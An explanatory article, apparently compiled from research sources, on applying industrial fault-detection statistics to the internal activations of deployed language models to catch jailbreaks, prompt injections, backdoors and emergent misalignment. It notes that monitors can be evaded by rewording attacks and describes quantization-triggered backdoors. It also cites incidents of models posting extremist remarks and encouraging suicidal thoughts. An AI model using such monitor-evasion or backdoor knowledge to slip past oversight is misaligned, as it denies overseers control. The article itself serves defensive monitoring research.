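# Industrial fault detection applied to the internal activations of deployed language models

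## What changes inside a deployed model, and what counts as a fault

In fault detection, a branch of control engineering, engineers monitor a running system's sensors to tell when something has gone wrong, then try to work out which part failed and why. Manufacturers have used statistics for this since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart drew up the first control chart at Bell Laboratories. An engineer collects readings while the plant runs well, estimates how much they normally vary, sets limits around that variation, and treats any reading outside them as an alarm.

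Like industrial equipment, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, run continuously, sometimes go wrong, and produce a huge stream of internal measurements. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argued that keeping a deployed model trustworthy is a problem of statistical process control, the engineers' name for Shewhart's method. Whether that method works on a model's internal measurements depends on what those measurements are and what makes them change.

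### Reading a model's activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. The model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine how each layer transforms its input. The activations differ with every text, even though the weights are the same for every user.

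In Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, each activation holds 4,096 numbers, according to *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026). With 32 layers, that makes about 131,000 numbers per token. The model already computes them to choose its next token, so a monitor can read them with little extra computation.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that reads a model's internal activations while it serves real users. An engineer writes a short specification of which layers and token positions to copy, and which detector receives the copies. Serving software packs many users' requests into one block of numbers and repacks it at every step, so the monitor has to work out each time which row belongs to which request. The engineer also chooses whether the detector runs inline or asynchronously. An inline detector makes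 the model wait for its result and can stop the reply, much as an interlock trips a machine in a plant, although on vLLM, a common serving engine, the engineer should expect at least one more token before the stop takes effect. An asynchronous detector reads from a queue and adds no delay, but like a plant recorder it can only observe, and by default it discards the oldest readings when it falls behind.

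### Probes and anomaly scores

Once a monitor has the activations, it needs a rule that turns them into a score. A probe is a small classifier that learns the rule from labelled examples: activations from harmful requests carry the label 1, and activations from harmless requests the label 0. The simplest kind is linear. For an activation *h* it computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

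Training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b* so that *p* is near 1 for the harmful examples and near 0 for the rest. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's layers contain, and only later as safety monitors, according to Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model on over a million labelled pieces of conversation. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory from token to token, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current one. It raises an alert at the first token whose score passes the threshold.

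An anomaly score does without examples of faults. The engineer gathers a reference set of activations from traffic taken to be normal, and the score measures how far a new activation lies from it. One common version, which *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) includes as a baseline, is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the safe examples and Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The scaling matters. Suppose one number in the activation usually varies by 1 and another by 10. A shift of 5 is then alarming in the first and unremarkable in the second. Plant engineers chart the square of the same distance as Hotelling's T², alongside statistics for patterns the reference data cannot reproduce (SPE) and for small shifts that accumulate (CUSUM).

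A probe may miss an attack that looks nothing like its labelled examples. An anomaly score may catch that attack, but it measures unfamiliarity, and many unfamiliar inputs are harmless. For example, a Welsh-language question about gardening can score high if the reference set is all in English.

### Counting a monitor's errors

To get alarms from either score, someone must set a control limit, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds it. Invented counts for one day's traffic illustrate how to grade the alarms.

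| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of real faults that raise an alarm, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise one, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Together, these rates are the monitor's operating point. More than half of the 190 alarms are false, even though both rates look respectable, because harmless inputs far outnumber faults. Raising the limit would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more faults.

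Researchers often report AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a limit. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fault scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. If two faults score 3 and 5, and three harmless inputs score 1, 2 and 4, the fault scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every fault scores higher than every harmless input.

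A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly. If half of all faults score above every harmless input and the other half score above exactly 98% of harmless inputs, the AUROC is 0.99. But an operator who can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand harmless inputs has to set the limit so high that the monitor misses half of the faults.

A published detection rate and its false-alarm rate can be measured in different units. Alfano and colleagues report that their probe detects 93.1% of harmful chunks, against 72.7% for a second language model reading the text, with both limits set to flag at most 5% of benign traces. A chunk is a single request, action or explanation, and a trace is a whole recorded conversation. The 5% cap applies to the data used to set the limits, so the rate on live traffic may differ. A language model labelled the chunks and left a chunk unlabelled when its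 reasoning did not settle on one answer, so the hardest cases probably count for little in the score.

### Where change comes from

A pump's readings drift as its bearings wear and its seals leak. A deployed model does not wear in this way, because its weights stay fixed until the company replaces them. If its activations shift, either someone has changed the weights or there has been a change in the traffic, the system that serves the model, or the conversation in progress. Any of these changes can be harmless. A lasting shift in activations or scores that does not come from misbehaviour is called benign drift, and a monitor has to tolerate a good deal of it.

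A deployed model's traffic changes when its users change. If a software firm signs up and its staff ask for security patches, the model's activations shift towards security topics, but nothing is wrong. The activations also shift towards security topics if other users later ask for help stealing passwords. Alfano and colleagues built their training data around this overlap between harmless and harmful requests. They count patch writing as always harmless, credential theft as always harmful, and network scanning as harmful only when its purpose is harmful.

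Companies also replace their models or fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. An update is harmful if an attacker has tampered with it or if its training data have made the model behave badly. But even an ordinary update can shift activations on every kind of prompt, because it changes the computation in many layers at once. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) is meant to cancel this general shift. It trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, so that a large mismatch on some other prompt points to hidden behaviour. For neural-network classifiers, *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) describes a test that a plant engineer would find familiar. It compares each update's internal change with those of earlier clean updates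 and flags the update when the squared Mahalanobis distance passes a limit.

The serving setup can change while the weights and the users stay the same. Computers round their sums, and the order of addition depends on how many requests share a batch, so the same text can give slightly different activations at different times. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes under one batch size and number format and tested them under others. When both runs read the same prompt, 0.076% of the probes' verdicts changed. During the model's own reply, 2.8% changed, mostly because rounding had led the model to choose a different word, after which the two replies diverged. The rate was 12.9% where the words differed and at most 0.15% where they matched. In one combination, Gemma-3-4B (a small Google model) run in float16, values overflowed the number format and most layers gave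 no usable activations.

*A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three serving faults, all infrastructure bugs, that degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. One bug sent 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, and 16% in the worst hour, to servers set up for much longer texts. Another was a compiler bug in the step that picks the next token from the computed probabilities. That step comes after the activations, so an activation monitor could at best have detected the bug's effects once a wrongly chosen token came back in as input. Anthropic also found it hard to tell the first complaints from normal variation in user feedback, a distinction that control limits are designed to make.

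The serving software also adds text to the model's input, including the system prompt, which contains a company's standing instructions to the model. Adding today's date to the system prompt shifts the activations but is harmless. In July 2025, however, a code update reintroduced outdated instructions to xAI's chatbot Grok, which posted antisemitic and other extremist remarks. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the system prompt, not the underlying model.

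Finally, activations change within a single conversation, because each new message adds to the text the model reads. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this change along the direction from a model's average activation when playing other characters to its average when answering as its usual helpful self. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models drifted slightly and stayed within their usual range. In therapy-like conversations they drifted much further, and in one of these Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Distance alone did not determine how often a model gave harmful answers. A model told to play a demon gave them more often than one told to play an angel, although both were about equally far from the usual assistant.

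Conversation can also change what a probe's score means. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe that separated true answers from false ones, then told the model that it was "opposite day". Within a few turns of this harmless game, the probe scored the false answers as the true ones. When the researchers refitted the probe with opposite-day examples in its training data, its readings on basic science held up through long role-play conversations, but its readings on the topic of the role-play still reversed.

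Behaviour also drifts within a session. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) records drift in 455 of 4,338 assistant turns across 449 sessions with voice-based care assistants. In most types of session, drift was rare at the start and most frequent in the later middle. These counts are based on the assistants' words, so they don't show whether the activations changed at the same time.

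### Faults of the input and faults of the weights

A jailbreak is an input worded so that a model does something it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as though the user had given it. Both are faults in the input. The model's weights are unchanged, and the next request may be ordinary.

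A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The model acts normally on clean inputs but gives the attacker's chosen output when a trigger appears. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) follows this usual definition. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow data, such as insecure code. Both are faults in the weights, so they remain until someone repairs or replaces the model. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly separates attacks during training from attacks during use. According to his slides, an attacker may need to poison as little as about 0.001% of the training data.

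How useful a reference set is depends on where the fault is. To catch a jailbreak, an engineer can record harmless traffic on the same model and look for inputs that depart from it. If emergent misalignment set in before the recording began, the monitor already treats the misbehaviour as normal, and the engineer needs an earlier or trusted model to compare with. A backdoor is also in the weights, but harmless traffic seldom contains the trigger, so a triggered input may still stand out. Many users quantize a model, storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory, and *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) describes tampered models that behave well at full precision and badly once quantized. Quantization is the trigger in these models, so it affects every input, and a triggered input may not stand out from the rest of the traffic.

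### The plant's terms and the model's

| In the plant | In the served model |
|---|---|
| Sensor | One number in an activation, or a score computed from many |
| Normal operation | The reference set: harmless traffic on one version of the model, served in one way |
| Fault | A jailbreak, prompt injection, backdoor, emergent misalignment or harmful serving error |
| Alarm | A probe score or anomaly score above its control limit |
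| Operator | The staff member or automatic rule that stops a reply, calls for review or withdraws the model |

The analogy with industrial fault detection is loose in places. Unlike a thermometer reading, a single number in an activation usually has no agreed meaning. A plant fault normally involves a part that has stopped working as designed, but a jailbreak may succeed even when every component of the model works. A person writing jailbreaks can also keep changing the wording until no alarm sounds, whereas mechanical wear involves no deliberate attempt to evade the sensors.

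Xie has a more basic objection to monitoring activations, which is that they differ from model to model and the people responsible for a deployed system often have no access to them. Xie would base monitoring on the record of prompts and replies and treat internal readings as an optional refinement. The objection is strong for a business that rents a model over the internet, but much weaker for the company that serves the model or for anyone running an open model on their own machines.

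Anyone with access to a model's activations can easily compute the statistics that industrial plants use to detect faults. It is much harder to show that the control limit produces the intended false alarm rate, that alarms coincide with harm, and that an alarm helps an engineer find its cause. The question is which of these parts of plant practice carry over to language models, and on what evidence.

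## How plants set control limits and count false alarms

Plant engineers collect reference data and calculate control limits in Phase I, then compare new readings with those limits in Phase II. A mistake in Phase I affects the monitor for as long as it runs. Much of the practice therefore consists of checking the reference data and the limits before relying on them.

### One sensor at a time

Shewhart's chart plots a sensor's readings in order, with a centre line at the reference mean μ and limits at μ − 3σ and μ + 3σ. The standard deviation σ measures how widely fault-free readings spread around the mean. A reading outside the limits prompts a search for a specific cause (Kourti and MacGregor, 1995). If fault-free readings follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, 0.27% of them still fall outside the limits.

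Engineers also want to know a chart's average run length, which is the mean number of readings up to an alarm. If each reading independently has probability *q* of raising an alarm, the average run length is 1/*q*. In normal operation that is 1/0.0027, or about 370 readings. At one reading every three minutes, this means a false alarm every 18 or 19 hours on average. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is only 2σ away, *q* rises to about 2.3%, and the chart takes about 44 readings on average to raise an alarm. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the exact values as 370.40 and 43.89.

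Those values hold only if the engineer knows μ and σ, and in practice both are estimated from the Phase I data. In the chapter's simulation of 10,000 estimates of σ by a standard method, half are too small and a tenth are less than 90% of the true value. An estimate 10% too small puts the limits at 2.7 true standard deviations, which cuts the run length between false alarms from 370 readings to about 144. The chapter corrects for this by widening the limits until a resampling calculation gives 90% confidence that the run length is at least as long as intended. Real faults then take slightly longer to detect.

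False alarms also multiply with the number of charts. Chiang and Braatz (2002), in *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics*, calculate the overall false alarm rate of *N* tests as

1 − (1 − α)^N,

where α is the rate of each test. The formula treats the tests as independent. A plant with 52 sensors, each on its own 3-sigma chart, would have at least one false alarm on 13% of its readings, or about one reading in eight.

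### Two sensors and Hotelling's T²

Separate charts can also miss an abnormal pair of readings when each reading is within its own limits, which Kourti and MacGregor illustrate with two correlated variables. Suppose two thermometers sit on the same pipe, and an engineer standardises their readings by subtracting each sensor's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In normal operation the readings have a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. At (2, 2), both readings are two standard deviations above their means, while at (2, −2) one is two above and the other is two below. Both pairs are within the 3-sigma limits, but heat alone would not produce (2, −2).

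Hotelling's T², the square of the Mahalanobis distance, takes the correlation into account. For a reading *x*,

T² = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄),

where x̄ and S are the mean and covariance matrix estimated from the reference set. For two standardised sensors with readings *a* and *b* and correlation *r*, it reduces to

T² = (a² + b² − 2rab) / (1 − r²).

T² is (8 − 7.2)/0.19, or 4.2, for the reading (2, 2), and (8 + 7.2)/0.19, or 80, for the reading (2, −2). If the engineer knows the true mean and covariance, and readings from normal operation follow a Gaussian distribution, 99% of those readings have a T² below 9.2. Only (2, −2) exceeds this limit, and it does so by a wide margin.

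When the mean and covariance are estimates, the limit has to be higher to allow for their errors. For *m* sensors and *n* reference readings, Rato and Reis (2013), in *Fault detection in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark process using dynamic principal components*, give it as

T² limit = [m(n − 1)(n + 1) / (n(n − m))] × F(α; m, n − m).

F(α; m, n − m) is the value that an F-distributed variable with *m* and *n − m* degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α. Standard tables list it. For the two thermometers and α = 1%, the limit is 21.4 with 10 reference readings, 13.3 with 20, 9.9 with 100 and 9.3 with 500.

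Because the denominator contains *n − m*, there must be more reference readings (*n*) than sensors (*m*). Otherwise, S has no inverse and T² cannot be computed. Even with 53 reference readings for 52 sensors, the 99% limit is about 17 million, compared with 79 if the mean and covariance were known, so hardly any fault could reach it. An activation from Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so the formula needs at least 4,097 reference activations to give a limit.

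An engineer also has to check the reference set for stray readings, which requires a different limit. Each reference reading helped to set the mean and covariance, so it pulls both towards itself and looks more normal than it should. The slides *Multivariate Control Charts* (2020) therefore base the Phase I limit for individual readings on the beta distribution, which has a maximum value. With 10 readings from the two thermometers, no reference reading can have a T² above 8.1, however strange it is. The 99% limit for checking these readings is 5.9. The Phase II limit, used for new readings, is 21.4, so an engineer who applied it to the reference set would never find anything to remove.

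### Many sensors: principal components and SPE

Rato and Reis recommend the plain T² chart for about a dozen sensors or fewer, and only if none nearly duplicates the others. When many sensors overlap, the reference data hardly vary in some directions. Inverting S means dividing by those tiny variances, so small estimation errors can produce huge values of T². The usual solution is principal component analysis (PCA), which separates the main patterns of variation from the rest.

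*Process Monitoring*, a set of lecture slides, divides Phase I into four steps: collect and standardise data from normal operation, fit the principal components, calculate the monitoring statistics, and calculate their limits. Standardising stops a pressure in kilopascals from outweighing a valve position in per cent just because its numbers are larger.

PCA then finds the direction along which the standardised readings vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction *v*ᵢ is a weighted combination of sensors. A reading's score along it is *t*ᵢ = *v*ᵢᵀ*x*, and the variance of that score in the reference set is λᵢ. The engineer keeps the first *a* components and calculates

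T² = t₁²/λ₁ + … + tₐ²/λₐ.

The retained components also give an approximate version of the reading, x̂ = t₁v₁ + … + tₐvₐ. The squared prediction error is the squared length of what is left over,

SPE = ‖x − x̂‖².

For the two thermometers, the first component is the direction in which both rise equally, with a variance of 1.9. The second is the direction in which one rises as the other falls, with a variance of 0.1. An engineer who keeps only the first component gets these results:

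| Reading | T² (99% limit 6.6) | SPE (99% limit 0.66) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4.2 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 16.8 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | 8 |

T² catches (4, 4), an extreme reading in which the thermometers still agree. It misses (2, −2) because that reading has no component in the retained direction, but SPE catches that reading at 12 times the limit. In a plant, a high T² with a normal SPE often means the process has moved unusually far in a familiar way, such as by running much hotter. A high SPE means sensors no longer move together as they did in the reference data, for example because one is broken.

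The T² limit uses the same F formula as before, with the number of retained components *a* in place of the number of sensors *m*. The usual SPE limit depends on the variances of the discarded components. If θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the sums of those variances, of their squares and of their cubes, then

SPE limit = θ₁ [c√(2θ₂h²)/θ₁ + 1 + θ₂h(h − 1)/θ₁²]^(1/h), with h = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²).

Here *c* is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, which is 2.33 for a 99% limit. In the example, the one discarded component has variance 0.1, so the formula gives the limit of 0.66.

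Engineers use judgement to choose how many components to keep, and their choice determines which statistic reacts to a fault. If the engineer in the example kept both components, (2, −2) would have a T² of 80 and an SPE of 0. Tamura and Tsujita, in *A Study on the Selection of Model Dimensions*, found the same effect in a simulated chemical plant with 16 sensors. Four standard rules gave 2, 3, 5 and 8 as the number of components to keep. For one fault, an erratic feed temperature, SPE was most sensitive with 14 components and T² with 15, far more than any of the rules gave. Their method for finding a better number needs examples of the fault, and not needing such examples is one of the main attractions of an anomaly score. They suggest running models with many different numbers of components side by side if there is enough computing power.

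Keeping more components led to more false alarms. Several of Tamura and Tsujita's larger models raised false alarms on about 40% of 10,000 new readings from normal operation, although the formula had set their limits for a 5% rate. Doubling or tripling the limits brought the rate below 5%.

Rato and Reis also warn that limits derived from theory can give widely different false alarm rates in use. They therefore collect a second set of normal data and adjust each limit by trial and error until exactly 1% of those readings exceed it. This gives a measured false alarm rate that holds as long as later operation resembles the second data set. It also lets them compare methods fairly, since a method whose limit is easier to exceed would otherwise seem to detect more faults.

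In Phase II, once the limits are set, the monitor standardises each new reading with the means and standard deviations from Phase I, calculates its scores, T² and SPE, and raises an alarm if either statistic exceeds its limit. Many plants add a rule against isolated false alarms. Tamura and Tsujita, for example, count a fault as detected only after six readings in a row exceed a limit. With a reading every three minutes, this delays the detection of even an obvious fault by 15 minutes. After an alarm, an engineer can use a contribution plot to see which sensors raised the statistic.

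### Small shifts that last

T² and SPE, like the Shewhart chart, test each reading on its own. A small fault may never push a single reading over the limit but still be clear over a long series. Two other charts accumulate evidence from earlier readings.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up how far readings have strayed from the mean. If *y*ₙ is the *n*th reading, standardised, the chart tracks

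Cₙ⁺ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁⁺ + yₙ − k)

for upward shifts, and a matching sum for downward ones. It raises an alarm when either sum exceeds *h*. The allowance *k* makes the sum drift back towards zero in normal operation, and the maximum stops a run of low readings from building up a credit that would hide a later rise. An engineer usually sets *k* to half the size of the shift to be detected. According to the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), no other chart with the same run length between false alarms detects a shift of that size sooner on average.

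*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh reading, the mean rises to about 56.5. The next five readings are 59.8, 59.5, 59.3, 55.7 and 57.2, all well inside the Shewhart limits of 35 and 65. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the CUSUM is 0.14 before the change and then rises to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, so it raises an alarm at the fifth reading after the change.

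The exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, plots a running average that gives recent readings more weight:

zₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)zₙ₋₁.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses, not a component's variance. A small λ gives the chart a long memory, and a λ of 1 turns it back into a Shewhart chart. Averages vary less than single readings, so the limits can be tighter. After the first few readings they settle at

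μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)).

With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, that puts them only 0.98 standard deviations from the mean.

The chapter calculates the average run length of each chart for shifts of different sizes:

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart, 3-sigma | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370.4 | 465.4 | 465.5 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
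| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM detects a one-sigma shift in about 10 readings, where the Shewhart chart takes about 44, and it goes longer between false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only for large shifts, so plants often run both. After a repair, engineers can start the CUSUM's sums at *h*/2 instead of zero to detect sooner if the repair did not work. This cuts the time to detect a one-sigma shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

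These run lengths assume a shift that persists. If a fault affects only one reading, a CUSUM has no series of deviations to add up. The run lengths also assume independent, normally distributed readings. Many plants don't meet this condition because temperatures and pressures change slowly from one reading to the next.

### Results on the Tennessee Eastman plant

Engineers rarely have records of a real plant with a known fault at a known time, so they compare methods on simulators. The most widely used is the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel of the Eastman Chemical Company published in 1993. It models a real plant, with the chemicals, reaction rates and operating conditions changed to protect trade secrets. Gases react to form two liquid products, a condenser cools the mixture, a separator and a stripper recover the products, and a compressor returns unused gas to the reactor.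 The standard data set has 52 variables, made up of 41 measurements and 11 settings that the control system adjusts. It covers 21 faults, including lost feeds, changes in cooling-water temperature, sticking valves and five faults whose causes the simulator's creators kept secret.

Rato and Reis fitted a PCA model with 17 components to normal data and set every limit for a 1% false alarm rate on a second normal run. They tested it on one simulated run for each fault. Each run lasts 48 hours and has 960 readings, three minutes apart. The fault starts after eight hours, so 160 readings come before it and 800 come after. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) defines the detection rate in the usual way for this benchmark, as the share of readings after the fault starts that raise an alarm.

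The table shows a selection of the results. The last column is a T² chart of Rato and Reis's own design.

| Fault | T² | SPE | T² on prediction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: change in the ratio of feeds A and C | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 6: loss of feed A | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 4: step in reactor cooling-water temperature | 21.8% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| 5: step in condenser cooling-water temperature | 25.7% | 21.7% | 99.9% |
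| 10: erratic temperature of feed C | 36.7% | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| 3: step in temperature of feed D | 3.6% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 9: erratic temperature of feed D | 3.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 15: sticking condenser cooling-water valve | 3.5% | 0.7% | 38.5% |

For 11 of the 21 faults, T² or SPE raised an alarm on at least 90% of the faulty readings. These faults tend to be severe. When feed A is lost, for example, the control system opens the feed valve fully without effect, the reaction dies out, and reactor pressure climbs to the safety limit. At one reading every three minutes, a 1% false alarm rate means each chart raises a false alarm about every five hours, which is still a noticeable burden.

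Fault 4 shows why plants use both statistics. T² missed it on nearly four readings in five, while SPE detected it on 98% of readings. The control system responds to warmer cooling water by changing the flow. This probably kept most readings near their normal values but broke the usual relation between the flow and the other sensors.

The control system also makes Fault 5 harder to detect, because it brings most variables back to their set points while the condenser's cooling water is still at the wrong temperature. T² and SPE then fall back below their limits, and an operator could wrongly conclude that the fault has gone. Rato and Reis's method predicts the current reading from earlier ones and charts the prediction errors, which stayed above the limit throughout the fault. Their result suggests that the sensor readings contained enough information to detect Fault 5, but T² and SPE missed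 it because they ignored the order of the readings.

Faults 3, 9 and 15 are much harder to detect. Their T² detection rates are around 3.5%, not far above the 1% false alarm rate, and SPE did no better on them than on normal data. Rato and Reis note that the three methods tested on the simulator in *Fault detection in industrial processes using canonical variate analysis and dynamic principal component analysis* (Russell, Chiang and Braatz, 2000) also failed on these faults. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection on Tennessee Eastman Chemical Processes* (2021) gives the usual explanation, that the faults cause no observable change in the mean or variance of the data.

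More flexible models have not solved the problem. *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (2021) tested PCA, a version of PCA that allows curved relations, an autoencoder (a neural network trained to reproduce its input) and a new method on Fault 15. All four missed between 94% and 97% of the faulty readings. Their false alarm rates ranged from 0 to 1.88%, but these differences mean little because the test run had only 160 normal readings, so 1.88% is three false alarms.

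Accumulating evidence across readings helps somewhat. A T² alarm rate of 3.6% is too low to identify any one reading as faulty, but it produces about 29 alarms over 800 readings, compared with 8 at a 1% rate. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) reports that PCA combined with a CUSUM can detect faults of this kind, but only relatively long after they begin.

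Many studies leave these three faults out, which changes the averages a lot. Chiang and Braatz's method, which tests single sensors and pairs of causally related ones, missed 14.4% of faulty readings overall but only 2.9% without Faults 3, 9 and 15. Its false alarm rate was 4.6%, so its results are not directly comparable with Rato and Reis's, which had a false alarm rate of 1%. Leaving the faults out is reasonable for ranking methods, since a fault that no method can detect doesn't help rank them. But an operator who wants to know how many faults will go unnoticed needs the figure that includes all three.

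A fault is also harder to detect when it affects only a small part of the monitored system. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) monitored ten copies of a revised Tennessee Eastman simulator together and introduced each fault into only one of them. PCA-based monitoring detected none of the faults, not even Fault 4. Methods that allow for nonlinear relations between sensors did better, which suggests that the faults changed the sensor data in ways that PCA, a linear method, could not separate from normal variation.

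### A more realistic version of the plant

All of these results come from simulators, which simplify real plants. The original Tennessee Eastman model uses a single temperature for the liquid and the vapour in each vessel. Chen, Wang and Luo (2019), in *Fault Detection Analysis Before and After Dynamic Model Reforming*, used a version that calculates the vapour's energy separately, so that its temperature and pressure can change quickly, as they do in a real plant. They trained one PCA monitor for each version on 500 normal readings, set its limits for 5% false alarms, and tested it on faults in the same version.

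Most results got worse. On Fault 4, the share of readings that T² classified correctly fell from 98.4% to 60.8%. This measure includes the 160 normal readings at the start of the run, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 16.7%. The detection rate, which excludes those readings, fell from about 99% to about 54%. Chen and colleagues also tested weaker versions of four faults. The score for Fault 1 hardly changed, but scores fell from 98.3% to 57.1% for Fault 3, from 80.0% to 49.7% for Fault 5, and from 96.8% to 46.7% for Fault 11, an erratic cooling-water temperature.

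The added realism may not fully explain the drop on Fault 4. Chen and colleagues report T² limits of 11.3 for the original version and 7.92 for the new one, which match the F formula for five and three retained components respectively. If the second monitor did keep fewer components, part of the fault's effect may have moved from T² to SPE, as in the thermometer example. SPE's score on Fault 4 fell only from 99.5% to 98.6%, so an operator watching both charts would have lost little. The score of a classifier trained on examples of faults also fell on the new version, but only from 94% to 88.5%.

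Detection rates also depend on the plant's control system. Chen and colleagues' T² chart caught nearly all of Fault 4 on the original version, while Rato and Reis's caught 21.8%. Chen and colleagues' score of 98.3% was for a weakened Fault 3, which other studies call undetectable. They used a different control scheme and number of components from Rato and Reis. A published detection rate therefore applies only to one combination of plant, controller and monitor, even when the fault has the same name.

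Chen and colleagues also tested each monitor on normal data from the other version of the plant. In both directions, the monitors raised a false alarm on every reading. The two versions settle at almost identical operating points, with all 11 control settings agreeing to within 0.1 percentage points, but the extra energy equation changed how the variables move together, and both T² and SPE depend on those relations.

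## Statistical theory: what control limits assume and what activations supply

Any control limit set for a 1% false alarm rate produces that rate only if the normal state stays the same and the reference set is free of faults. The textbook formulas also require plenty of reference data and independent readings that roughly follow a normal distribution. A detection rate measured in tests carries over to real use only if faults do not adapt to the monitor. Language-model activations fully meet few of these conditions, though there are workable remedies for several of the conditions where they fall short.

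### Enough reference data

Suppose an engineer records one 4,096-number activation from each of 200 harmless prompts. The sample covariance matrix S then has a rank of at most 199, so the reference data don't vary at all in at least 3,897 independent directions. This means S has no inverse, and the engineer cannot compute T². The engineer can use the pseudoinverse instead, which ignores those directions, but the resulting statistic is often poor.

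Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much detection suffers when the covariance matrix is estimated from few samples. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers, to sort chatbot requests, and used the Mahalanobis distance to flag unfamiliar kinds of request. The AUROC was about 0.85 with a covariance matrix estimated from 60 sentences and 0.99 with one estimated from 30,000. At a limit that caught 95% of unfamiliar requests, the false alarm rate fell from 38% to 4%. Most of the gain in AUROC came from the first 400 sentences, although 400 is too few for the matrix to have an inverse.

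Even when the sample covariance matrix can be inverted, estimation error can inflate T². With 8,192 reference activations, twice the number of dimensions, new harmless inputs would have an average T² of about 8,200, compared with 4,096 if the engineer knew the true covariance. The 99% limit for a known covariance is about 4,310, so nearly every harmless input would raise an alarm. The F formula corrects the limit if the data are normally distributed, but it does not restore the sensitivity lost by estimating the covariance. Robinson and Latimer (2025) note in *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T² in High Dimensions* that the T² test is inconsistent when the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of samples, meaning that its detection rate need not approach 100% as the data grow.

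A common remedy is shrinkage, which mixes S with a simpler matrix that always has an inverse:

S′ = (1 − γ)S + γ(tr(S)/d)I.

Here *d* is the number of dimensions, tr(S)/*d* is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. The engineer can instead use a diagonal covariance, which keeps each dimension's variance and sets all correlations to zero, or project the data onto a few principal components. *ReMaD* (2026) uses projection to avoid dividing by tiny variances.

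The two thermometers from the previous section, whose readings have a correlation of 0.9, show what each remedy gives up.

| Method | Normal reading (2, 2) | Faulty reading (2, −2) | 99% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 4.2 | 80 | 9.2 |
| Shrinkage, γ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 42 | 7.8 |
| Diagonal covariance | 8 | 8 | 12.7 |
| First principal component | 4.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

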